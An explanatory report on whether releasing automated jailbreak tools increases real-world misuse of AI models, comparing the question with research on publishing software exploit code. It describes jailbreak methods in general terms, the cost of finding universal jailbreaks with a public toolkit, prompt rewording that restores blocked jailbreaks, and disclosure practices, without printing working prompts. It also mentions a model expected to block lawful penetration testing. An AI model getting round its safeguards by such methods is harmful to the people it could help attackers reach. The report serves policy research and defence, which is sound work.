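# Does releasing automated jailbreak tools change real-world misuse of AI?

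## What a jailbreak tool is and how its release could lead to harm

Companies that run AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude build in safeguards so that the models refuse certain requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions or help breaking into computer networks. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give such help anyway. People have traded handwritten jailbreaks online since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Researchers and hobbyists have since written automated jailbreak tools, which are programs that generate, test and improve jailbreaks with little human work. Many of them put these tools online for anyone to download, and people disagree about whether that changes what criminals and other attackers do.

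The case for openness relies on attackers already having the means to jailbreak models. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that describes the public test suite JailbreakBench, notes that most jailbreak code is already open, so "malicious users already possess the means to produce adversarial prompts". But Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test suite from an industry consortium, warn that publishing exact prompts and reusable templates may make misuse easier. Both can be right, because an attacker who could already find some jailbreak still saves effort when a better one, or a tool for making them, is released for free. Neither argument is supported by a count of attacks caused by a release.

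### Safeguards, jailbreaks and fixes

Developers train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. Many companies also add safeguard classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. Companies can also monitor accounts by logging what users send and flagging unusual activity, so an attacker who fails a few hundred times in a row risks being noticed.

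Layered defences make an attacker's job harder because a harmful request has to get past several systems instead of one. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes two results that show how much the difficulty varies. In January 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, reported that over 1,700 hours of attempts on its defences had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Testers did find narrower jailbreaks. In April the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

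Some of the demand for jailbreaks comes from people doing lawful work. Penetration testers, for example, attack a client's systems with permission to find weak points. Anthropic expects its model Claude Fable 5 to block penetration testing as well as hacking, because the model cannot easily distinguish a hired tester from an intruder. A jailbreak tool's download count is therefore a poor measure of criminal use.

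Much of the evidence on how publication affects attackers comes from software security, which uses the following terms. Exploit code is a program that takes advantage of a flaw in software. A proof of concept only shows that the flaw can be used, while a weaponised exploit is reliable and easy enough for real attacks and often comes inside a larger tool. A flaw is "exploited in the wild" once attackers have used it on real targets. A patch is an update that the software's maker releases to remove the flaw.

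An AI company's fix is more loosely defined as any change that stops a known jailbreak. The company can make the change on its own servers, without waiting for users to install anything, but the underlying weakness may remain. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested jailbreaks collected from the internet against the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023. About 71% of them now succeeded less than 10% of the time. But rewording 10% of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%.

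Even that much is impossible with an open-weight model. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and once a developer posts them, anyone can download, alter and privately run the model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, stress that nobody can recall released weights. Some people alter or train open-weight models until they rarely refuse. Users of these "uncensored" models don't need a jailbreak.

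### Four things a researcher can publish

Debates about "publishing jailbreaks" often group together releases that save an attacker very different amounts of skill, time and money. The release that saves the least is a finding, which states that a weakness exists and may give a success rate. For example, *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards wear down over long conversations, names the general kinds of framing that worked but withholds the wording. A reader learns which kinds of framing to try but still has to write the prompt, pay for access to a model and keep trying when attempts fail.

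Turning a published finding into a tool is taking less work. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) presents a system that turns published jailbreak papers into runnable attacks, and *Paper2Skill* (2026) does much the same with reusable test modules. Both are meant for safety testing, and both papers warn that they may lower the barrier to misuse. Where such systems work well, a sufficiently detailed finding can become a tool in a step or two.

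A single working prompt saves more effort, and does so immediately, because its user needs no skill beyond copying and pasting and no money beyond the price of access to the model. It also soon stops working, because companies look for widely shared prompts and block them. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) reports that some people who discover a jailbreak keep it to themselves for this reason. Posting a prompt can therefore get it blocked for people who were already using it privately.

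A dataset of jailbreak prompts mainly saves attackers the time of collecting them. Shen and colleagues gathered 1,405 from Reddit, Discord, websites and existing collections. They promised to share the anonymised set with other researchers, arguing that awareness would help companies build stronger defences. An attacker with such a set can try another prompt when one fails, but many of the prompts will no longer work, and someone has to find the ones that do.

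An automated tool saves its user from sorting through existing jailbreaks and, more importantly, makes new ones when the old ones stop working. The best available cost figures come from *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. The researchers built a toolkit that combines 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, and tested it on four leading models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The toolkit found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers estimate that finding one this way, if it exists, would cost more than $14,000.

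These prices assume that the attacker already has the toolkit. They exclude the labour of building it, which the study does not estimate and which a public release would spare other people. A novice gets some benefit from such a tool, but an expert gets much more. Of 1,000 attacks that the software assembled at random, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 385 of the 500 that an experienced tester specified by hand from the same parts.

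Researchers disagree about which of these releases is most dangerous. *JailBound* (2026), a method for testing where models stop refusing, was released with its code but without the prompts it generated. Failure-First, a small research project, did the reverse. Its *Should We Publish AI Attacks We Discover?* says the project published what its attack generator had found but withheld the generator, because it would let anyone produce attacks at scale. Maple and colleagues withhold prompts, templates and code. CNAS places an openly published prompt further along its scale of diffusion than an openly published technique. The disagreement is partly about time, since a prompt is most useful to an attacker on the day it appears, whereas a tool may remain useful after companies have blocked the first attacks it produced.

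Nearly all the well-known tools are intended for defenders. Microsoft released PyRIT in 2024 for security teams that test AI systems. HarmBench and JailbreakBench, also from 2024, are for researchers who compare attacks and defences, and JailbreakBench requires contributors to submit their jailbreaks openly so that others can check the results. *Jailbreaker* (2026), from the security company SpecterOps, gathers many published techniques into one consistent workflow, which saves testers, and anyone else who downloads it, from writing their own temporary scripts.

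### From release to harm

A release leads to harm only if an attacker learns of the tool and gets it running. The tool must then work on a current model, and the model's answer must be useful. Finally, the attacker must act on the answer, and someone must be hurt as a result.

The early steps toward misuse look easy, at least for people with some technical confidence. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of its tests, a person could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes of searching. Whether they work on a current model depends heavily on the model. Maple and colleagues ran eleven known kinds of attack against eight open-weight models, and the average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. The average understates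 what a determined person can do, since an attacker can try every attack and keep whichever one works.

Showing that a jailbroken model's answers are useful is harder than most success rates suggest. StrongREJECT, another test suite, was created because simple yes-or-no scores count a jailbreak as a success when the model stops refusing, even if it says nothing of value. Timm and colleagues required answers to be specific, relevant and actionable, but did not check whether they were accurate or how much they would help a real attacker. Earlier research had found that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, an effect known as the "jailbreak tax". Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable, so it offers less protection than it once did.

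After that point the tool plays no further part. A person who has a correct answer about a chemical weapon still needs materials, a place to work and the will to act. For this reason, when Maple and colleagues decided what to publish, they asked, for each kind of harm, whether attackers mainly lack information or material resources. Fewer steps remain in computer crime, because much of what the attacker needs is itself code. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, describes a Russian-speaking actor who built a commercial attack product on jailbroken Claude models. The case shows that the later steps can happen, but it does not by itself show that the actor used a released tool to jailbreak the models.

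A release matters only if it gets someone past at least one step where they would otherwise have stopped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people with harmful plans hear of a new tool and 200 of them use it to jailbreak a model. If 180 of the 200 would have managed with a prompt from a forum, an uncensored model or a less guarded competitor, the release has changed the prospects of 20 people, and only some of those will get a useful answer and act on it. The release's marginal effect is the misuse that occurs with it minus the misuse that would have occurred without it. Logs of the tool's use would overstate this effect because they would include all 200 users.

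The harm from releasing a jailbreak tool depends partly on which other models attackers can use. Timm and colleagues point out that an attacker refused by one model can look for another that will help. A tool that breaks only the best-defended model adds little to crime if a weakly defended one gives equally good answers, but it adds much more if the best-defended model can do something the others cannot. The same release may therefore do almost no harm by helping with phishing emails but serious harm by helping with cyberattacks at the limit of what AI can do.

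### From release to defence

Defenders can download the same tool. They run it against a model or a product built on one, find a jailbreak, and either fix the problem or report it to the company that can. The fix then protects against attackers who would have used that jailbreak or a similar one.

One technical reason to expect this to work is that developers need specific examples of failure to train a model against them, as Bengio and colleagues explain, and a tool produces examples in bulk. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which introduces an automated attack on the strongest defences, states the general view of testers that the best way to develop strong safeguards is to try repeatedly to break them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on universal jailbreaks, Davies reports that the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months, which he credits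 to engineering investment. The figure does not show how much of that investment drew on public tools rather than private testing by the companies and their partners.

A public jailbreak tool helps defenders, like attackers, only to the extent that it gives them something they would not have had anyway. If a company's own staff would have found a jailbreak a week later, the tool has gained the company a week. The benefit is probably larger for a business that builds a product on somebody else's model and has no team to look for jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues caution that developers can train a model on the published test prompts, which raises its score without making it more resistant to new attacks.

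Reporting a jailbreak to the company is often the weakest step in getting it fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that many AI companies offer no official way to report a jailbreak, and that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reward programmes for jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction bind participants to secrecy. Anthropic has since opened a less restrictive channel, but only for cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent the maker of Grok a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received an automated reply. Because companies may not respond or may require secrecy, many people who find jailbreaks post their results on X. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do this kind of testing themselves, so they have an interest in better channels, but the absence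 of a reporting address is easy to check.

The exposure window is the time between a jailbreak technique becoming available to attackers and its ceasing to work on a target. When a researcher publishes without warning, defenders learn of the technique at the same time as attackers, who can use it until it is fixed. Coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the affected company first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay, aims to eliminate this window. Practice varies. The JailbreakBench team shared its jailbreaks with leading AI companies before going public. Shen and colleagues notified five organisations and had heard back from one by the time they submitted their paper. *ADVERSA* reports that nobody was notified, on the ground that the framings were already widely known. Coordinated disclosure does not protect copies of an open-weight model that have already been downloaded,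 and for those the window stays open as long as anyone keeps the files.

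## How to tell whether a release changed misuse

The effect of releasing a jailbreak tool is the difference between the misuse that follows and the misuse that would have occurred without the release. If somebody posts a tool in March, nobody can observe how much misuse there would have been in April had it stayed private. Every estimate therefore relies on a substitute, such as misuse in the month before the release or misuse of a similar model that the tool cannot break.

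In AI policy, this approach comes from the dispute over open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging such models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond closed models and older technologies such as web search. The six steps of their framework are to name the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, give evidence of added risk, consider how easily new defences could deal with that added risk, and state the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In early 2024 they judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had tools for that, but considerable for fake sexual images, because adapted open models let people without editing skills make pictures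 of a specific person.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's study of its gpt-oss models, compared them with open and closed models that people could already use. But most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

The main objection is that the baseline changes with each release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that total risk can keep growing if each new model is allowed to be slightly worse than existing ones. The same could happen with jailbreak tools. If ten releases in a row each cut the cost of a jailbreak by 10%, none looks important, but together they cut it by about 65%. This is a good reason to estimate the effect of a whole series of releases as well as the latest one.

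Some researchers express the effect as a ratio instead of a difference. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) multiplies the number of attackers by the number of attempts, with and without AI, and divides one product by the other. Its figures come from a model of attackers' behaviour, because nobody can observe the world without AI. A ratio also doesn't show scale, since a rise from 2 attacks to 4 and a rise from 2,000 to 4,000 are both doublings.

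### Why a simple comparison misleads

One test is to compare targets that have a public attack tool with targets that don't, but a difference between them doesn't prove that releasing the tool caused it. Software security has data for this comparison. Cyentia, a security research firm, reports that attackers were seven times as likely to exploit flaws with published exploit code. A hypothetical example shows how a figure of that size could arise even if publication had no effect.

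Suppose there are 10,000 software flaws. Attackers find 1,000 of them attractive, perhaps because the software is widely used, and exploit 20% of these. They exploit 1% of the other 9,000. Publishing exploit code changes neither rate. Researchers also prefer the attractive flaws, and publish exploit code for 60% of them and 5% of the rest.

| Invented example | Attractive flaws | Other flaws | All flaws |
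|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws with public code | 600 | 450 | 1,050 |
| Exploited | 120 (20%) | 4.5 (1%) | 124.5 (11.9%) |
| Flaws without public code | 400 | 8,550 | 8,950 |
| Exploited | 80 (20%) | 85.5 (1%) | 165.5 (1.8%) |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1 | 1 | about 6.4 |

Within each group, an attack is equally likely with or without published code, and attackers would have exploited the same 290 flaws if no researcher had published any. Someone who sees only the last column would wrongly conclude that publishing code makes an attack about 6.4 times as likely. The error comes from ignoring attractiveness, which is a confounder, a third factor that influences both publication and attacks.

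In *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams analysed attacks on more than a million computers and found that mass attackers favour flaws that are easy to exploit and do a lot of damage. Researchers can also write code for easy flaws more easily, which makes ease of exploitation a confounder. With AI, the confounder is likely to be a model's popularity, which attracts both people who write jailbreak tools and people who want to misuse the model.

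Sorting flaws into similar groups does not help if defenders notice some attacks more readily than others. Security teams detect many attacks with rules that look for known patterns, and Cyentia lists writing and testing such rules among the uses of published exploit code. In *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit*, Shoaib, Suh and colleagues (2026) examined 45 flaws, 37 of which received a published detection rule. For 33 of those 37, the exploit code came before the rule, by a median of 22 days. This order does not prove that the rule writers used the code, but Shoaib and colleagues also built a program that turns exploit code directly into working rules. Suppose, in the invented example, that defenders notice 80% of attacks on flaws with public code and 50% of attacks on the others. The recorded attack rates for the attractive flaws would then be 16% with public code and 10% without it, a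 ratio of 1.6, even though publication had no effect on attacks.

An AI company that filters for a popular tool's prompts would bias its own logs in the same way, because the filter would detect that tool's users and miss people with private jailbreaks.

Records of attacks can be wrong. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, found that one of their data collectors had logged the publication of exploit code as an attack. This error produced 40% of the attack dates in their first measurement. Anyone using those dates to test whether publication leads to attacks would have found that the two coincided exactly. Even after the correction, most of the dates were when a catalogue listed a flaw as exploited, which may be years after the first attack.

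Attacks sometimes begin before an exploit is published. *Attributing Hacks* (2016) describes how hackers tend to keep a working exploit to themselves while vulnerable targets are plentiful, then sell or publish it once the targets run out. Less skilled attackers then pick it up, which can produce a second wave of attacks. Publication does cause some attacks in such a case, but attributing all attacks on the flaw to publication would wrongly include the first wave.

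Attackers can also switch technique, which researchers call displacement. When people who used to copy prompts from a forum move to a new automated tool, use of the tool rises but total harm may stay the same. Displacement can also happen when a tool or model disappears from a platform. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that users archived over 5,000 models for making deepfakes and re-uploaded them to another platform, Hugging Face. A researcher tracking only the original host would have missed the re-uploads and wrongly counted the models' disappearance as a success.

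### Designs that do better

An event study counts attacks in the weeks before and after a release and looks for a break in the trend. It follows the same target through time, so it avoids comparing popular targets with obscure ones. Its weakness is that other events in the same weeks can also affect the count. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, found that several AI topics shifted after ChatGPT's release and around the time that Claude 2, Llama 1 and Google's Bard appeared. With launches so close together, timing alone cannot show which of them mattered.

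An event study of a jailbreak tool would need a clear release date, which many tools lack. The paper may appear months before the code, and a toolkit like FAR.AI's consists mostly of techniques that were already public. The study would also need daily counts of jailbreak attempts, including refused ones, from the AI company's logs. Because companies keep changing their filters, these counts would have to come from one fixed detector run over the whole period.

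A matched comparison pairs each case with others that resemble it in everything except the factor being studied, as in medical research on smoking and lung cancer. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013) uses that analogy and proposes matching software flaws by product, year and kind of damage. Matching would remove the false 6.4 in the invented example if the researcher could measure what made a flaw attractive.

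*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) is the closest thing to a matched study of jailbreak sharing. It examines Tensor Trust, a game in which players wrote instructions for a language model guarding a virtual bank account and tried to trick the models guarding other people's accounts. Players could read every attack on their own account. The study matched each attack text a player received with up to five texts that had circulated among similar players in the previous 24 hours without reaching that player. Within a week, players reused 10.0% of the texts that had broken their own defence, compared with 0.03% of the matched texts.

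People copy attacks they have seen work. The study can't show whether they attack more as a result, because it compares different texts for the same player at the same moment. The copying came mainly from players who were already attacking others, and some of the copied attacks probably replaced attacks they would have made anyway. The game also rewarded attacks, so we can't infer much from its reuse rates about how many ordinary users would turn to crime. To repeat the study with real jailbreaks, a company would need to recognise individual jailbreaks in its logs and find unpublished ones that worked as well as the published ones.

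A difference-in-differences study combines the two approaches. It takes the change in a group affected by an event and subtracts the change over the same period in an unaffected group. The method assumes that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the event.

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, applied this method to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding software flaws. The comparison group was Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Mosk checked that the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and that the analysis showed no effect when the launch was falsely dated a year earlier.

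The comparison still had a problem because attacks on Chinese products took longer to detect. Evidence of those attacks appeared a median of 175 days after a flaw was published, while the median for the Glasswing firms was the day of publication. Of the Glasswing flaws that attackers exploited, 57% were already under attack when they became public. Mosk therefore added a second comparison group of 26 large non-Chinese firms, where attacks come to light about as quickly as at the Glasswing firms.

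The share of Glasswing flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change relative to the second group. The share fell because the Glasswing firms were disclosing many more flaws, most of which attackers did not exploit. The harmful share of an AI company's traffic could likewise fall because the company gained ordinary users, even if misuse did not decline. Mosk's counts could rule out a doubling of attacks, but they were too small to rule out a moderate change either way. The study concerns a tool given to defenders, so its result does not carry over to a public jailbreak tool, but the same checks apply.

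The natural comparison for a jailbreak tool is between a model it breaks and a similar one it does not. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that harmful attempts on model A rise from 1,000 to 1,500 a month after the release, while those on the unaffected model B rise from 1,000 to 1,300. Subtracting the second rise from the first gives an effect of 200 extra attempts a month. But both models might have reached 1,400 without the tool, with 100 attempts then moving from B to A because of it. The total is 2,800 either way, so the tool would have added no attempts overall. Companies would have to pool their logs to detect this shift, and they would still miss anyone running an open-weight model in private.

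### Unplanned releases and withdrawals

Researchers choose when to publish, and may publish because a technique is already spreading. The timing of a leak, a ban or a police raid doesn't depend on that choice, so its effect is easier to separate from what attackers were already doing.

Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT was such an event. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared Italy with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unaffected places, and found that Italians' searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose after the ban, as did use of the anonymity network Tor. *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of the ban's effect on programmers, limited one of its tests to the first week because people got around the ban. A study of a withdrawn jailbreak tool would likewise need to measure misuse soon after the withdrawal, before users found a replacement.

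The best-measured withdrawal of a tool came in December 2022, when police seized 49 web domains of services that charge a few dollars to flood a website with traffic until it stops working. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) combined millions of attack records from several sources with data on visits to the seized sites. They found that global attack volume fell by 20–40%, but for about six weeks at most. Over half of the seized sites returned, within a median of one day, and a second round of seizures had little effect. The drop is good evidence that easy access to a tool can affect the amount of crime, at least briefly.

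A ban on one channel may achieve less. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) studied three sites after a large deepfake forum closed and the US House of Representatives passed a law against such images. Activity on all three stayed at or above the level the synthetic control predicted. The study treats the closure and the vote as one event because they happened so close together.

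Jailbreak tools are harder to study this way because deleting one from a code-sharing site leaves every downloaded copy working. The closure of a paid jailbreak service would make a cleaner test.

### From online attention to completed harm

All these designs need something to count, and the things easiest to count are furthest from harm. The evidence ranges from online attention, through attempts and successful outputs, to completed harm.

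Online attention includes downloads, forum posts and searches. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine fraud communities on the darknet forum Dread and found that mentions of AI rose from 1.4 per month before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 per month afterwards. Only 8 of the 1,102 mentions came from the communities devoted to carrying out fraud and laundering the proceeds. Criminals may discuss working methods in private, so the 8 mentions could undercount their discussion of AI, but most of the twentyfold rise came from people learning about hacking and fraud.

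An attempt is stronger evidence, since somebody has at least sent a request. But attempts almost inevitably jump after a release, because researchers, hired testers and curious people all try the new tool. A company can learn more by checking what the accounts asked for and whether they kept trying after the first few days.

Counting successful outputs means judging whether the model actually helped. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined about 50,000 public conversations in which Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had generated an image. An automated check flagged 2,643 of them as sexualised images of real people made without consent. Human annotation lowered the estimate to about 1,500, or 3%. The study can't give a success rate because it left out conversations in which Grok produced no image. Its sample also begins in February 2026,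 after Grok's image editing had launched, so it has no baseline from before the launch. For this kind of abuse, producing the output and causing harm are nearly the same event, because Grok posts the image publicly as soon as it makes it. Someone would still have to act on instructions for a weapon or a cyberattack before they caused harm.

Completed harm matters most, but it is the hardest to trace to a tool. Sundriyal and colleagues cite FBI figures for 2025 of over 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud, with losses above $893 million. Those totals do not separate fraud that used jailbroken models from fraud that used voice-cloning software or ordinary models that never refused. An investigator would need the offender's prompts, account logs or computer to connect even one of those losses to a released jailbreak tool.

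## What happened to attacks after exploit code was published

Security researchers have published exploit code for thousands of software flaws, and several groups have studied what attackers did afterwards. Attackers appear to ignore most flaws that have public code. When code or full technical details come out early, attacks tend to start sooner and reach more organisations. Findings differ on whether the total number of attacks rises.

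### How often attackers exploit flaws with public code

The most quoted figures come from *Prioritization to Prediction*, a series of reports by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute in which Cyentia analysed Kenna's data. Kenna sold software that helps companies decide which flaws to patch first, so it had an interest in showing that some flaws deserve priority. Volume 1 (2018) covers 94,597 flaws in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue, and is the source of the sevenfold difference in attack rates between flaws with and without public exploit code. Volume 7 (2021) repeats the count for 59,695 flaws that entered the list between 2017 and 2020. The last four rows of this table are calculated from the first three.

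| | Volume 1 (1999–2017) | Volume 7 (2017–2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws with public exploit code | 22.4% | 6.5% |
| Flaws exploited in the wild | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Flaws with both | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Exploited share of flaws with code | 5.4% | 20% |
| Exploited share of flaws without code | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| Ratio of the two shares | about 7 | about 8 |
| Exploited flaws with no known public code | 33% | 65% |

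In the newer data, 80% of the flaws with public code had no detected attacks. About two thirds of the flaws that attackers exploited had no known public code. Some attacks don't need exploit code. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types database commands into a website's form. Differences between the two columns don't establish a trend, because Kenna added new sources of attack data between the volumes and the CVE list grew much faster after 2017.

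Counting every listed flaw avoids arguing from a few famous attacks, but two sources of bias remain. Researchers and attackers often prefer the same flaws, and many sensors cannot recognise an attack until someone has written a detection rule for it. In Volume 1, sensors had recorded attacks on only four flaws before their exploit code came out, and the number rose about fivefold in the following month. Kenna and Cyentia warn that new detection rules based on the code may explain the jump.

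Volume 7 also reports that, among flaws that attackers exploited, those with public code saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without it, across six times as many organisations. Cyentia later wrongly described the 15-fold figure as applying to flaws whose code came out before the patch. The original comparison covers code released at any time, so it cannot show whether waiting for a patch before releasing code helps.

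To address the objection that attackers need no code for some flaws, Kenna and Cyentia repeated the comparison using only flaws that let an attacker run commands on a remote computer. The ratio rose to nearly 30. But averages like these depend heavily on a few flaws. In volume 6 (2020), they examined 473 exploited flaws from 2019. For three quarters of them, fewer than 1 in 11,000 organisations had detected an attack, and for only 6% had at least 1 in 100 done so. A handful of very popular flaws that also had public code could therefore account for most of the 15-fold difference.

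Flaws in Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-to-run exploits, are a little under twice as likely to be attacked as flaws with any public exploit code (37.1% against 20%). This is a fairer comparison than the common claim that weaponising exploit code raises the chance of an attack from 3.7% to 37.1%, because the 3.7% rate covers all flaws, including the great majority with no public code. Cyentia's co-founder Jay Jacobs explained the 3.7% and 37.1% figures in a Kenna podcast, *Is GitHub a Source for Exploits?* (Mellinger, 2021).

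Jacobs also stressed that the figures show only a correlation. One reason for caution is that some proofs of concept work only if the attacker already has full control of the target computer. Such flaws are hard to turn into weaponised exploits, and few attackers would want them.

### Which flaws get public code, and when

Exploit code isn't published at random, which makes its effect on attacks harder to measure. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) covers 75,807 flaws over six years and reports public exploits for 3,164 of them, about 4%. The median time to publication was two days, but the mean was 91 days because some code appeared much later. Some types of flaw were also much more likely than others to have public exploits.

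Householder and colleagues measured when exploit code was published, but not whether anyone used it in an attack. Their result still matters for studies of attacks, because when code follows the announcement of a vulnerability by only two days, the effects of the two are very hard to separate. Patches often arrive in the same few days, so if attacks then rise, the attackers may have learned what they needed from the announcement, the code or the patch.

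The dates in the CVE list can mislead because entries often appear weeks after a company has patched the flaw. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, matched 11,079 public exploits to CVE entries and found that 80% had come out before the entry. To compare exploits with patches instead, it looked up the patch dates by hand for a sample of 500 exploits for serious flaws. Researchers had published 14% of them before the patch, 23% in the week after it and 50% within a month after it.

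Researchers also write code for flaws that are already notorious. El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya (2022), in *Beyond the Surface*, collected 47,285 repositories of exploit code from GitHub, the most popular site for sharing code. The repositories covered only about 3% of the flaws recorded from 2017 to 2021. The three flaws with the most repositories were among the most serious of the decade, including Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used software Log4j. Attackers would have wanted to exploit Log4Shell regardless of how many people posted code for it.

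Some of this code is useless to attackers. El Yadmani and colleagues found signs of malicious intent in 899 repositories, or 1.9%, including code that attacks the person who runs it. A count of public exploits therefore overstates how many working exploits attackers can get.

### Releasing code before the patch

Volume 6 of the Kenna series compared exploited flaws by whether exploit code came out before or after the patch. When the code came first, attacks happened an average of 47 days earlier. Volume 7, which had a longer record of attacks, found a difference of 98 days. The gap between the two groups grows over time, so a longer study produces a larger average, and Kenna and Cyentia advise readers not to focus on the exact number.

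The 98 days are the difference in average timing between two sets of flaws. Help Net Security's news article *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* wrongly describes them as a period in which attackers hit computers faster than defenders can protect them.

Part of that difference may come from late patches rather than early attacks, because both volumes count the days from the release of the patch. Suppose that flaws in two products become public on 1 January, exploit code for both follows on 10 January, and attacks on both begin on 1 February. One company releases its patch on 1 January and the other on 1 March. Attacks on the first product then begin 31 days after its patch, while attacks on the second begin 28 days before its patch. The 59-day difference comes entirely from the patch dates. Users of the second product are worse off because of the late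 patch, not the timing of the exploit code.

Kenna and Cyentia tested whether early exploit code helped organisations patch faster or helped security firms write detection rules sooner. In the first year, organisations took an average of 63 days to patch when the code came before the patch, compared with 53 days when the patch came first. Detection rules took a median of 27 days when the code came first and four days when the patch did, according to SC Magazine's *Publishing exploits early doesn’t encourage patching or help defense, data shows*. Slower rules would make attacks look later, so better detection probably does not explain the shift towards earlier attacks.

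Kenna and Cyentia say they ruled out all other explanations, but they did not test whether attacks had sometimes prompted the release of the code. If attackers are already using an unpatched flaw, a researcher may publish code to help others find and block it. The code would then not be the reason the attacks came early. Volume 6 suggests this is possible in a minority of cases, since attacks on 7% of the flaws it covers came before the patch, the CVE entry and any public code.

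The slower detection rules suggest that the two sets of flaws also differed in how their disclosure was planned. Kenna and Cyentia suspect that rules come out faster when the researcher, the software maker and the security firms plan the disclosure together. Software makers that join in this planning may also be better at getting patches to their users, so some of the apparent benefit of holding back the code may come from having a well-organised software maker.

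### Following attacks before and after disclosure

Following the same flaws over time avoids some of these problems. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) searched traffic from 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no ordinary users, for attacks on 328 flaws picked at random from a public database. The honeypots recorded all their traffic during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003.

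Some of the 328 flaws were still secret when the honeypots recorded the attacks. Arora and colleagues used these flaws as the comparison group in a difference-in-differences study. They estimated that publishing a flaw without a patch increased attacks by 0.74 per computer per day, and that releasing a patch for an already public flaw reduced them by 0.48.

The estimated effect of publication is less reliable than it appears. It averages eight comparisons between successive periods, and the whole increase comes from the first three, which gave estimates of 2.58, 1.66 and 1.87 more attacks a day, each with a standard error of about 2. The other five estimates were small and mostly close to zero. In the comparison with the largest estimate, attacks on public flaws rose by only 0.31, and the rest of the effect came from a fall in attacks on secret flaws. A regression that allowed for lasting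 differences between flaws put the effect of publication at just 0.11 attacks a day. Attackers had targeted only 44 of the 328 flaws, so there was little data on attacks.

The design removes two important biases. Nobody had to notice or report an attack for it to count, and Arora and colleagues could use later detection rules to find earlier attacks in the recordings. But honeypots catch mostly indiscriminate attacks and miss those aimed at a particular company. The study measures the effect of publishing information about a flaw, but it cannot isolate the effect of exploit code, because the estimate for code in its most detailed model is based on a single flaw.

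Researchers who searched the download histories of 11 million computers found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. Nobody had previously known about the early attacks on 11 of these flaws. The early attacks lasted 312 days on average, and the volume of attacks grew by as much as 100,000 times after disclosure.

That is strong evidence that many more attackers join in after disclosure. The multiple is so large partly because the early attackers had chosen only a few targets, so even a modest number of later attacks would be many times the earlier count. Attackers had also already found all 18 flaws worth using. Disclosure may increase attacks much less for the thousands of flaws that nobody was exploiting beforehand. It usually brings a patch and technical details as well as code.

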